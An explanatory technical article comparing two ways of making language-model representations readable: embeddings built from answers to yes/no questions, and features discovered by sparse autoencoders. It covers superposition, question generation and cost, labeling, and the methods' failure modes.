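# Question-specified features and features discovered by dictionary learning: two ways to make a model's representations readable

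## What are the two ways to give a representation named dimensions?

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. It cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. The list that a layer computes for a token is called an *activation*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied small models, including Pythia-70M, in which the lists that pass from layer to layer hold 512 numbers each. A *text embedding* is a similar list of numbers that represents a whole sentence or document, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search and clustering tools use embeddings, and many embeddings are taken directly from a language model's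 activations.

People cannot read either kind of list. Two embeddings may lie close together without showing what their texts have in common. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) call modern embeddings essentially black boxes. They argue that this opacity is harmful in fields such as neuroscience and social science, where the goal is a trustworthy interpretation, and has held back the use of embeddings in high-stakes work such as medicine.

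Researchers have two main ways to produce a list whose entries have names. They can write the names first, as questions, and record the answers for each text. Or they can train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to break activations into recurring parts, which they then name.

### Why single numbers seldom have a meaning

Part of the trouble is that the coordinates are often arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment about word embeddings. If we multiply every embedding by a random invertible matrix and build its inverse into the next weights, the model behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate holds a different number. So there is no reason to expect the 37th coordinate, for example, to mean something. Other layers do have special coordinates, because the network applies a nonlinear function to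 each one separately. Elhage and colleagues call only these coordinates *neurons*, and some neurons have a readable meaning.

Most neurons in language models do not correspond to a single concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes polysemanticity as pervasive in state-of-the-art models.

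The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction, spread over many neurons, with some overlap between directions. Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in small networks that had to represent five properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. They varied how often each property was present. When the properties were present most of the time, the model represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, with each property absent four times out of five, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap does harm only when two properties are present together, which seldom happens when properties are rare. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n*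 directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so large networks have even more room for superposition.

These were toy networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites later evidence of superposition in the early layers of a real language model. Superposition is not the only reason a neuron may respond to several properties. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four mutually exclusive properties, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the model must guess among three tokens whenever the neuron is off, and its average loss (the penalty for poor prediction) is ¾ ln 3,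 about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two properties, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.7, so training for prediction favors the neuron that responds to two. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to build models whose neurons each responded to one property from the start, but gave up the idea partly for this reason. The remaining option is to compute a second, readable list alongside the unreadable one.

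The entries of such a list are called *features*, a word with more than one meaning. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as one of the numerical values that represent an input, and a *concept* as a qualitative characteristic, put into words, that an input may or may not have. A feature is interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. By this definition every neuron is a feature, though rarely an interpretable one. Elhage and colleagues instead used "feature" to mean a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, whether or not anyone understands the property yet. Reilly, Shain and colleagues (2024), in *What we mean when we say semantic*, note that "concept" also has different meanings in philosophy, linguistics and psychology, and their group of 52 scholars resorted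 to voting on definitions for 17 such terms.

### One sentence, two remedies

In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) ask three questions about the sentence "A study shows that exercise is good for health": is it about health, is it about politics, and does it describe research? A language model, the *answering model*, answers yes, no and yes. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the sentence becomes [1, 0, 1]. Each number is the value of a *question feature*. The question sets the feature's meaning before anyone looks at the sentence. The features capture only the answers to these questions, so "A study shows that smoking is bad for health" also becomes [1, 0, 1].

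Dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders, finds the dimensions first and names them afterwards. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) pass each text through a *reader model* (Llama 3.3 70B) and take the activation at one layer for every token. A sparse autoencoder, trained to rebuild such activations from a few active units out of a large set, then converts each activation into 65,536 numbers, most of them zero. They keep each unit's highest value across the tokens, which gives one list for the whole text.

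Suppose that unit 20,417, an invented example, is active on the sentence about exercise. To find out what a unit stands for, Jiang and colleagues give a language model ten phrases on which the unit is active and ten on which it is not, and ask what the active ones have in common. If the active phrases for unit 20,417 dealt with jogging, vitamins and sleep, the model might answer "health advice", which would become the unit's *label*. A *dictionary feature* therefore has a value before it has a meaning, and the meaning is a hypothesis based on a few examples. However, this method can find the feature without anyone thinking to ask about health.

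### The text, the answer and the model

The last entry of [1, 0, 1] could mean that the sentence describes research, or that the answering model judged that it does. Someone might also take it to mean that the *studied model*, the one whose internal representation they want to understand, registers that the sentence describes research when reading it.

The first two can easily differ. The sentence gives a study's conclusion but not how it was reached, so a strict reader could well answer no. Oda and colleagues' method allows such disagreements. Small regression models, trained on a language model's answers, estimate the probability of a yes, and a threshold turns the estimate into a 1 or a 0. Performance on their three tasks peaked with the threshold at about 0.3, so an entry can be 1 even when the estimated probability is below one half. Oda and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too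 low, the model's standard for "yes" may diverge from a human reader's.

It is harder to go from a property of the text to a claim about the studied model, because a property can be real and relevant to the task without the model encoding it in an accessible form. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary networks to grade arthritis from knee x-rays, then used a *probe*, a simple predictor, to read clinical concepts such as bone spurs from the networks' activations. The probe's average error was 0.68, against roughly 0.53 for networks trained to represent those concepts. Radiologists use these concepts to grade arthritis, yet the ordinary networks graded it about as well as the others. For the attributes of birds in photographs, the probe was wrong 9.3 per cent of the time and the purpose-built networks about 3 per cent. An accurate answer about an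 input is therefore weak evidence of what a given model encodes about it.

Dictionary features are learned from activations, so they are primarily features of the reader model. This is their main appeal when the reader model is also the model being studied. Jiang and colleagues instead use them to interpret data, and they say explicitly that one reader model is enough even when a different model wrote the texts. For instance, they used Llama's activations to find that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities in its replies more often than nine other models. This finding describes Grok-4's replies, but they did not examine Grok-4's own activations. Even for the reader model, it is unclear whether the features are part of the model or only a way to describe it. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after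 the fact. They leave the question open, but they find similar features in different models and take this as a sign that features exist beyond any single model.

Much of the comparison between the two remedies depends on which of these objects is meant. If questions detect a topic in documents more accurately than dictionary features do, that result is about documents and shows little about what a model computes. A dictionary feature may also contribute to a model's computation but be a poor detector of whatever its label describes.

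### Where the two approaches come from

Psychologists were naming dimensions by hand well before language models existed. They asked people to list the properties of familiar things, standardised the wording, and recorded each property as present or absent. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* describes this procedure. The best-known collection, by Ken McRae and colleagues, covers 541 concepts. Its entry for celery, which *Statistical Analysis of Multisensory and Text-Derived Representations on Concept Learning* reproduces, includes "is_green", "has_stalks" and "eaten_with_dips". *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* provides newer norms, with an average of about 22 features per object.

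In *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (2009), Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues came close to the modern question feature. They paid people online to answer 218 questions about 60 words, such as whether the thing is man-made and whether you can hold it, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then trained a model to predict the answers from brain scans of people thinking about the words. For pairs of words absent from training, the model matched scans to words correctly 80.9 per cent of the time. When they replaced the answers with counts of how often each word occurs near 5,000 common words, accuracy fell to 69.7 per cent.

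Koh and colleagues built named dimensions into the predictor. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a set of concepts that people have chosen, such as ten clinical variables for a knee x-ray, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Versions of the idea date from 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues closed the accuracy gap on x-rays and most of it on birds, and a user could correct a mistaken concept and see the final prediction change. A year later, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) traced the concept predictions back to the images and found that they corresponded to nothing meaningful there, so naming a dimension after a concept does not guarantee that the concept determines its value.

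Bottleneck models also needed training examples annotated with every concept. Language models removed that need, since they can answer a new question about a text without any examples. In *CHiLL*, McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) had a radiologist write questions about chest x-ray reports ("Does this patient have a normal cardiac silhouette?"), used the language model Flan-T5 to answer them, and fed the answers to a simple linear classifier. The radiologist checked 50 reports by hand, and the extracted answers were reasonably accurate. Benara and colleagues (2024) introduced QA-Emb, an embedding made up entirely of answers to yes/no questions such as "Does the input mention time?".

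Dictionary learning comes from research on vision. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) describes an algorithm that looks for a set of image elements from which any small patch of a natural photograph can be accurately rebuilt using only a few at a time. Trained on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the algorithm learned 192 elements. Most were short, oriented, edge-like patterns at different positions and scales, much like the patterns that excite certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals, although nobody had told the algorithm to look for edges. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), covers the case in which the elements outnumber the dimensions of the input, the situation superposition would create inside a language model.

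Manaal Faruqui and colleagues later described text embeddings in the same terms, as sums of a few feature vectors, according to *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023). In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to a language model's internal activations, using all its layers at once. Cunningham and colleagues describe that work as similar to their own. In the autumn of 2023 Cunningham and colleagues, and then Bricken and colleagues, published sparse autoencoders trained on language models' activations. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where they worked, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, lists DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text among the things those features represent, most of which can't be seen in any single neuron.

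Both approaches now produce a list of named numbers for a text, and the choice between them depends on three things. The first is what each reveals about the contents of a model rather than of a text. The second is how easily an outsider can check that a dimension's name is accurate. A single question is easy to check against a text, but the most detailed level of Oda and colleagues' hierarchy has 13,914 questions, and a dictionary label must be tested against activations that most readers will never see. The third is whether the two approaches can be combined, using a dictionary to find concepts that nobody thought to ask about and written questions to define them.

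## How does a list of questions become a representation?

The answers to a list of yes/no questions form the representation. The harder parts are choosing the questions and handling the computation needed to answer them. Benara and colleagues faced both problems when they built QA-Emb, and later methods differ mainly in how they deal with them.

### Choosing questions for a task

Let *Q* be a list of *d* questions. QA-Emb maps a text *x* to a vector v_Q(x) with *d* entries, each 0 or 1. Benara and colleagues wanted a list that would help predict a person's brain activity, recorded by fMRI during a story, from the last ten words the person had heard.

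They made the prediction with ridge regression, which gives every question a weight and adds up the weights of the questions answered yes. Suppose that for one spot in the brain "mentions a place" has a weight of 0.4 and "contains dialogue" a weight of −0.1. A snippet with both then gets a predicted response of 0.3. Ridge regression looks for weights that make the errors small, but it also penalises large weights, so that it does not fit noise. In its usual squared form, with Yᵢ for the measured response to text xᵢ and θ for the weights, the loss of a list is

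L(Q) = min over θ of [ Σᵢ (Yᵢ − θ·v_Q(xᵢ))² + λ‖θ‖² ]

where λ sets the price of large weights. The best list is the *Q* with the lowest loss.

This definition contains one search inside another. The inner search, for the weights, is easy and has an exact solution. The outer search, for the questions, is hard because a question is a string of words and can't be adjusted by tiny amounts to reduce the loss, as a network's weights can. The set of all valid yes/no questions is also hard to specify. Even finding the best 29 questions in a fixed pool of 674 would mean searching more than 10⁵⁰ combinations.

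Benara and colleagues therefore replaced the outer search with prompting. They gave GPT-4 six prompts, which produced a pool of 674 questions. Some prompts asked for questions about the meaning of any input or about sentences from a first-person story. One asked for properties that neuroscience and psychology suggest might matter to the brain, and another included sentences from the data and asked for questions that fitted them. Benara and colleagues also describe a closer substitute for a real search, in which a language model is given the texts with the largest prediction errors and writes new questions aimed at those. The actual list came from GPT-4's guesses, and nobody knows how far it is from the best list as the formula defines it.

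Benara and colleagues then used the data to prune the list of questions. They used the elastic net, a form of regression with a second penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Their version predicts many outputs at once and keeps or drops each question for all of them. A stricter penalty leaves fewer questions. They then fitted an ordinary ridge regression to the remaining questions. One pruned list of 29 questions predicted one listener's brain responses slightly better than an older set of 985 word-based features.

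A language model can also do the pruning, since the features are written in plain language. In a small test on four collections of short texts, including film reviews and financial news, Benara and colleagues started with 100 questions, 25 written for each collection. They asked GPT-4 which of the 100 were relevant to each collection, and it kept about 26 on average. Pruning doubled the gap between the average distance across categories and the average distance within them, from 0.095 to 0.191. Irrelevant questions reduce this gap because their answers add differences between texts that are unrelated to the categories.

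### The price of an answer

QA-Emb calls the answering model once for every pair of question and text, so 674 questions and 100,000 texts require 67.4 million calls. At 100 answers a second, this would take 674,000 seconds, or nearly eight days. Limiting each answer to a single token reduces the computation, and the model can also store its computation on a text and reuse it for the next question. Averaging several models or prompts, as Benara and colleagues did for a small gain in accuracy, multiplies the number of calls.

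The job costs less than the number of calls suggests. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of a much larger job, asking 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million articles in MS MARCO, a standard collection for testing search engines. With 20 questions to a prompt, this would take 4.4 billion prompts and cost $244,551 with GPT-4o-mini, or about $7.3 million with the larger GPT-4o. At the same price per answer, 67.4 million answers would cost roughly $190 with the small model and $5,600 with the large one. So even at 2024 prices, a research group could afford to question a corpus of 100,000 texts directly, but the operator of a search engine could not afford to do the same for its collection.

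To save compute, both groups trained another model to imitate the answers. Benara and colleagues gave RoBERTa, a small language model, 674 outputs, one per question, so that a single pass over a text produces the whole vector. On two stories kept out of training, its answers matched those of the original model, Llama 3 8B, 88.5 per cent of the time. The brain predictions were almost as accurate as before, because each combines many questions and many snippets, so individual errors partly cancel.

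A match of 88.5 per cent is less reassuring for someone who wants to read the vector, because about 78 of the 674 entries differ for an average snippet. The figure also needs a baseline, because the answer to most questions is usually no. When Sun and colleagues generated questions in the style of QA-Emb for general texts, about 17 per cent of the answers were yes, so a model that always answered no would have been right about 83 per cent of the time. If the snippets from the stories had a similar balance, 88.5 per cent would be a modest improvement on always answering no.

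Distillation also requires many answers. The small model learned from about 83 million answers about 123,203 snippets, more than the 67.4 million needed to question 100,000 texts directly. Distillation therefore saves work only when the same questions will be put to far more text later, or when a much smaller training set is enough.

### Questions that separate neighbours

Sun and colleagues argue that general prompts produce many questions that are too generic to tell similar texts apart, and too many for which the answer is yes for nearly every text. Their method, CQG-MBQA, is designed to find questions whose answer is yes for one group of texts and no for its closest neighbours.

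They illustrate the idea with animals. Suppose the target group is whales and dolphins, and the other groups include sharks and rays, and giraffes and deer. The answer to "Does it live in water?" is also yes for sharks, and the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is also yes for giraffes. Among these groups, the answer to "Does it use echolocation to hunt?" is yes only for whales and dolphins. It is also yes for bats, which were in none of the groups, so a question written to separate a few examples can still be useful for others.

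To do this with real text, Sun and colleagues computed embeddings for 6.8 million texts and grouped them by similarity into 5,000 clusters. For each cluster, they showed GPT-4o-mini 6 texts from that cluster, 18 from the three nearest clusters and 18 from the rest of the corpus. They asked it for ten questions whose answer was yes for all of the first 6 texts and no for all the others. The prompt also discouraged "and" and "or", because in early trials the model had met the conditions by joining two simple questions instead of finding a property that the texts shared.

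A language model does not reliably follow such instructions, so each candidate question was then tested on ten new texts: five from its own cluster, three from neighbouring clusters and two from elsewhere. Its quality score is the share of yes answers among the five texts from its own cluster minus the share among the other five.

For example, a cluster might contain five articles on the benefits of exercise, and the candidate question might be "Does the text report a health benefit of exercise?" Suppose the answer is yes for four of these articles and for one of five texts outside the cluster, an article from a neighbouring cluster on diet. The score is then 4/5 − 1/5 = 0.6. The broader question "Is the text about health?" might get a yes for all five articles in the cluster, but also for the three outside texts that come from neighbouring clusters, which gives 5/5 − 3/5 = 0.4. "Is the text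 written in English?" would score 0, even if every answer were correct, because the answer is yes for all ten texts. The score measures only how well a question separates the cluster from other texts, so a high-scoring question may still be unimportant.

The score is also coarse, because with ten test texts it moves in steps of 0.2. For a question whose true rates are 80 and 20 per cent, its standard error is about 0.25. A single comparison between scores of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore means little, but across 5,000 clusters the filter should still remove most of the bad questions.

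Sun and colleagues kept up to four of the best questions from each cluster and skipped any whose embedding was too close to that of a question already chosen (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). This left 9,614 questions, out of a maximum of 20,000 at four per cluster.

To answer the questions, they trained a small network for each one, with an ordinary embedding of the text as input. Oda and colleagues later adopted the same kind of network. GPT-4o-mini supplied about 1,000 example answers per question, for $31 in total. With about $10 of computing time, the MS MARCO job cost $41 instead of $244,551. Each network is in effect a probe, and because its input is the embedding rather than the text, it can recover only what the embedding retains.

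### From specific questions to general ones

Nearly 10,000 questions are too many for anyone to read, and Sun and colleagues' method offers no principled way to shorten the list. Oda and colleagues arranged their questions in levels. They divided the same 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, then split every cluster into five, three times in succession. This gave 200, 1,000 and finally 4,996 clusters, because a few were too small for the last split. At every level they generated and filtered questions much as Sun and colleagues had. Smaller clusters produce narrower questions. The second level has 861 questions, the third 3,462 and the fourth 13,914.

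They then linked each question to a more general one from its parent cluster in the level above. A language model rewrote the questions as statements. For example, "Is it about marathon training?" would become "It is about marathon training." A second model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, estimated the probability that the specific statement entails each candidate from the parent cluster. The candidate with the highest probability became the parent question. A reader can then replace several narrow questions with the broad one they share.

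The links are imperfect. For many pairs of levels, only a little over two thirds of the specific questions entail their linked general question with a probability above one half. In their own example, Oda and colleagues replace a question about whether the information relates to health or medical conditions with "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" An article on health insurance or depression could easily get a yes to the first question and a no to the second, supposedly broader one.

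Oda and colleagues tested each level on three standard tasks and compared the results with earlier ones. The similarity score is the rank correlation between how close two sentences' vectors are and how alike people rate the sentences. The clustering score measures how well automatic groups match known categories, and the retrieval score measures how near the top of the search results the relevant documents appear. Each score is an average over several datasets, with 100 being perfect.

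| Representation | Dimensions | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions prompted from examples, QA-Emb style | 10,654 | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Contrastive questions (CQG-MBQA) | 9,614 | 77.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| Hierarchy, level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| Hierarchy, level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Hierarchy, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| AnglE, the embedding behind the answers | 1,024 | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

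The top two rows come from Sun and colleagues, who used the same kind of answer predictor for both, so the large difference between them is mostly due to the questions. A list of 861 good questions beats 10,654 mediocre ones on two of the three tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to QA-Emb, which was designed for questions tailored to one task, because Sun and colleagues adapted its most general prompt to texts of every kind.

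Increasing the number of questions from 3,462 to 13,914 adds half a point on similarity and about one point on clustering. Retrieval gains more, but it also falls furthest below AnglE, the embedding from which the networks predict the answers. Knowing that two sentences are both about medical research may be enough to judge whether they are alike. A search has to find one document among thousands on the same subject. Those documents will share most of their answers, so retrieval suffers more when no question captures a detail.

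Oda and colleagues also checked whether the general questions do worse because they are general or because there are fewer of them. They compared the upper levels with random samples of the same number of questions from the deeper levels. On the similarity task, the level made little difference when an estimated probability of 0.3 was enough for a yes. When a yes required 0.7, the general questions did better, especially in short lists, because most of the narrow questions then got a no for almost every text.

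### Anchor texts instead of questions

One way to shorten the vector is to allow finer values than yes or no. Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, replaced the questions with up to 500 *anchor texts*, which are real passages from a corpus. Each entry in the vector is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new text and one anchor. They chose anchors by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds the passage farthest from those already chosen, so that the anchors spread over the whole range of subjects. In their example, the title of a paper on recognising names in text scores 0.76 against an anchor on the same subject and 0.36 against one on antenna design.

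With 500 anchors and AnglE embeddings, LDIR scored 82.8 on similarity, 38.7 on clustering and 46.7 on retrieval, on the same datasets as in the table. It beats every list of questions there with far fewer dimensions, and it needs no language model to write or answer questions. The choice of anchors hardly matters once there are enough of them, since 800 random anchors did about as well as 800 selected ones.

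Wang and colleagues concede that similarity to a passage has a less explicit meaning than an answer to a question. A passage has many properties, and a reader can't tell from the similarity score which of them the new text shares. In *QIME*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran LDIR on a note about a patient with lung cancer and chest pain, and one of the three closest anchors was a horoscope for people born under the sign of Cancer.

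### Where the method breaks

The most obvious failure is a wrong answer. Benara and colleagues tested several answering models on 54 datasets with known answers to questions such as whether a text contains irony, is spam or supports feminism. Accuracy was fairly high on average but poor on some datasets. The models did worst on "Is the input about math research?", where they were little better than chance. The negative examples came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered yes to most of them because they were full of numbers and notation. The test texts averaged more than 50 words and the questions were harder than those for the ten-word story snippets in the brain study, so the test probably underestimates accuracy in that study. But such errors are a concern for contrastive questions, which are meant to distinguish a topic from closely related ones.

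A trained predictor adds its own errors. Sun and colleagues report that theirs reproduces GPT-4o-mini's answers with 96 per cent accuracy, but only about 12 per cent of those answers were yes, so a predictor that always answered no would have reached 88 per cent. When the predictor answered yes, GPT-4o-mini had also answered yes 74 per cent of the time, so about one in four of the 1s in a vector, which are the entries a reader looks at, does not match GPT-4o-mini's answer. The language model's answers can also be wrong. If 90 per cent of them are right and the predictor matches 96 per cent of them, the predictor is right between 86 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on whether its departures correct the model's mistakes or add to them.

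Some questions have no single right answer. Sun and colleagues discuss a trial of cocoa and cognitive function in elderly people. The answer given to "Is the research aimed at understanding or treating neurological conditions?" is yes, which they count as a success, but a neurologist might well object that ordinary ageing is not a neurological condition.

People often disagree about such judgments. For *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked 921 people to rate from 0 to 6 how strongly various properties apply to a word. Agreement between single raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.40 when the word stood alone. It fell to 0.27 when the word appeared in a sentence written to weaken the property, and to 0.24 in a sentence written to strengthen it. The average of eight raters was much more reliable, at 0.72 to 0.84. One person's yes or no is therefore a noisy standard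 for checking an entry. *SCRIBE* keeps the graded scale for its own features and averages the ratings of four language models. This average correlated with published human ratings at 0.77, compared with 0.61 to 0.74 for the individual models.

Their data also show why a cut-off between yes and no needs care. The models ranked words much as people did but gave lower ratings. For words on their own, the average rating was 2.2 for the models and 3.2 for people. A cut-off at 3, the middle of the scale, would turn the average human rating into a yes and the average model rating into a no, even though the models and people may agree on which words have more of the property.

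Applying a threshold to a predicted probability creates a similar problem. Sun and colleagues set theirs at 0.5, but because yes answers were rare, they made each yes count about 7.5 times as much as each no in training. If the true probability of a yes is *p*, a predictor that minimises such a loss will output 7.5p / (7.5p + 1 − p), which reaches 0.5 when *p* is 1/8.5, or about 0.12. An ideal predictor would therefore enter a 1 whenever the chance of a yes exceeded 12 per cent. This fits the errors they report, since the predictor finds 97 per cent of the true yeses but also produces many false ones. A higher threshold would make the 1s more reliable, but Sun and colleagues found that it made the vectors worse at judging similarity.

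Redundant questions do less obvious damage, by making importance scores misleading. Among the 29 questions that survived Benara and colleagues' pruning, one asks whether the sentence mentions a specific location or place, and another whether it *references* one. These two rank lowest, with importance scores of 0.547 and 0.545, compared with 1 for the top question. If two questions always get the same answer, ridge regression splits the weight equally between them, because two weights of *w*/2 carry a smaller squared penalty than one weight of *w*. Merged into a single question, the pair might have ranked first. Three more of the 29 concern dialogue. With this much overlap, the ranking is a poor guide to what matters. Sun and colleagues' similarity filter would probably catch the two questions about places. But because it compares questions rather than their answers, it can miss two differently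 worded questions that get the same answers throughout a corpus. It may also discard one of a pair such as "Does the text support the policy?" and "Does the text oppose the policy?", which are both needed to recognise a neutral text.

Better predictions don't settle which questions belong on the list either. Microsoft's *automated brain explanations* describes how the QA-Emb group later cut its list to 35 questions. A referee of that work points out in *Open reviews* (2026) that one could rotate the 35 dimensions, so that each new one is a mixture of the old, and predict exactly as well with completely different weights. The rotation also leaves the ridge penalty unchanged. Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment similarly scrambled word embeddings without changing the model's behavior. The rotated dimensions would no longer be answers to questions, so the originals are easier to read,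 which is a good practical reason to prefer them. But the accuracy of the predictions is no evidence that the brain, or a language model, divides things up the way the questions do.

Finally, a vector contains no information about a property that no question covers. Tang and colleagues applied Sun and colleagues' general-purpose list to the note about the lung cancer patient. The highest-scoring questions asked whether the article discusses medical conditions or treatments, whether it is "devoid of promoting extreme diets or quick fixes", and whether it is factual and not anecdotal. The answer to all three is yes, but none would help a doctor distinguish this patient from others. Tang and colleagues made a medical list instead. They clustered five million paragraphs from medical papers, used a standard medical vocabulary to identify the concepts in each cluster, and gave those concepts to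 the language model that wrote the questions. On medical texts, the resulting 8,855 questions raised the average clustering score from 41.1 to 43.6 and the retrieval score from 26.4 to 32.2. Some of that gain may come simply from using medical papers, since the older list came from general text.

The more specific questions also introduce new errors. The top question for the same patient became "Is there a focus on pain control in terminally ill or cancer patients?", but the note describes a diagnosis and does not mention pain control. Tang and colleagues then stopped answering the questions. They gave a 1 to the 256 questions whose embeddings were most similar to that of the text, with an adjustment to avoid near-duplicates, and a 0 to the rest. The scores rose again, to 44.9 and 41.1. A 1 now means that a question is relevant to the text, whether or not its answer is yes. The note says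 that doctors suspected a heart attack and that a scan found no blocked artery, so a question about whether the patient had a heart attack could easily get a 1.

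## How does dictionary learning find features, and how are they named?

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so naming them is a separate step, and it is less reliable than finding them.

### One activation, step by step

The network has two parts. The *encoder* turns an activation x, a list of D numbers, into a longer list z of M numbers, one for each dictionary feature. The *decoder* turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Peng and colleagues use:

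z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small across a large sample of activations.

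With more features than dimensions, a network can rebuild every activation perfectly from meaningless features, so training must also keep most of z at zero. One way is to add an *L1 penalty*, which is the sum of the values in z multiplied by a constant λ, to the error. Another is the *top-k* rule, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

Take an invented activation with two numbers, x = (3, 4.5), and a dictionary of three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder's weights for them be (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let all the constants be zero. The encoder computes

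- feature 1: 3 − 4.5 = −1.5
- feature 2: −3 + 4.5 = 1.5
- feature 3: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.4

ReLU sets the first value to zero. With k = 1, the top-k rule removes the second as well, which leaves z = (0, 0, 5.4). The decoder returns 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32), and the squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09.

Another list, z = (3, 4.5, 0), would rebuild the same activation exactly, using two features instead of one. Its values add up to 7.5, so with λ = 0.1 its total loss is 0.75. The single feature has a lower loss, 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63. If λ were below about 0.04, the two features would have the lower loss. The researcher chooses the strength of the penalty, and this choice helps determine whether an activation is represented by one feature or two.

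The L1 penalty has a side effect called *shrinkage*, which makes feature values slightly too small. In the example, 5.35 gives a lower total loss than 5.4, although 5.4 rebuilds the activation better. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the top-k rule, which avoids shrinkage. To deal with *dead* features, which stop responding to anything during training, they added a second loss that trains these features to predict the error the active ones leave behind. No features were dead at the end.

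The top-k rule allows the same number of features for every token, however complicated the context. *JumpReLU* lets that number vary by giving each feature its own learned threshold θ. Values above the threshold pass unchanged, and all others become zero. With θ = 2 for every feature in the example, 1.5 becomes 0 and 5.4 stays 5.4. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active features instead of the sum of their values. That number changes only in whole steps, so a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't affect it, and training has to use an approximate gradient.

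*Matryoshka* autoencoders, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues described in 2025, address *absorption*, in which a general feature in an ordinary dictionary may fail to activate on specific cases because a narrower feature has taken over its role. A feature for animals might respond to cats and horses but not to dogs, if the direction of a separate dog feature already includes what animals have in common. This saves one active feature, but a reader wouldn't guess that the feature labeled "animals" excludes dogs. A Matryoshka autoencoder arranges its features in nested groups, for example the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. Each group must rebuild the activation using only its own features, and training minimizes the sum of their errors. The smallest group has too few features to represent each breed of dog separately, so it tends to learn general features, and the larger groups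 add detail. The result resembles Oda and colleagues' levels of questions, but the levels are learned in training instead of written by people.

### From tokens to documents

An autoencoder trained on a language model's activations produces one list of feature values per token, so a document of 500 tokens gives 500 lists. Jiang and colleagues reduce these to one list by keeping each feature's maximum across the tokens. Another option is the mean, which can give different results. For example, a feature with the values 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 over five tokens and one with the values 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 both have a mean of 1.2, but their maximums are 6 and 2. The maximum suits a property that appears in a single phrase, such as an insult, while the mean suits one that runs through the whole text, such as its language.

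The maximum also depends on the length of the text, because every extra token is another chance for a feature to activate by mistake. If that happens on one token in a thousand, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such error. When Jiang and colleagues compare how common a feature is in different collections, they count only documents in which it is active on more than one token, which removes some of these errors.

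Other systems take features only from the end of the text, where the model has already processed everything before it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, use the last few tokens or their mean. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses only the last token to compare test sets for language models. Its autoencoders allow 50 or 100 active features per token, so each text gets at most that many, and none of them may represent a topic that matters only in the middle of a long document.

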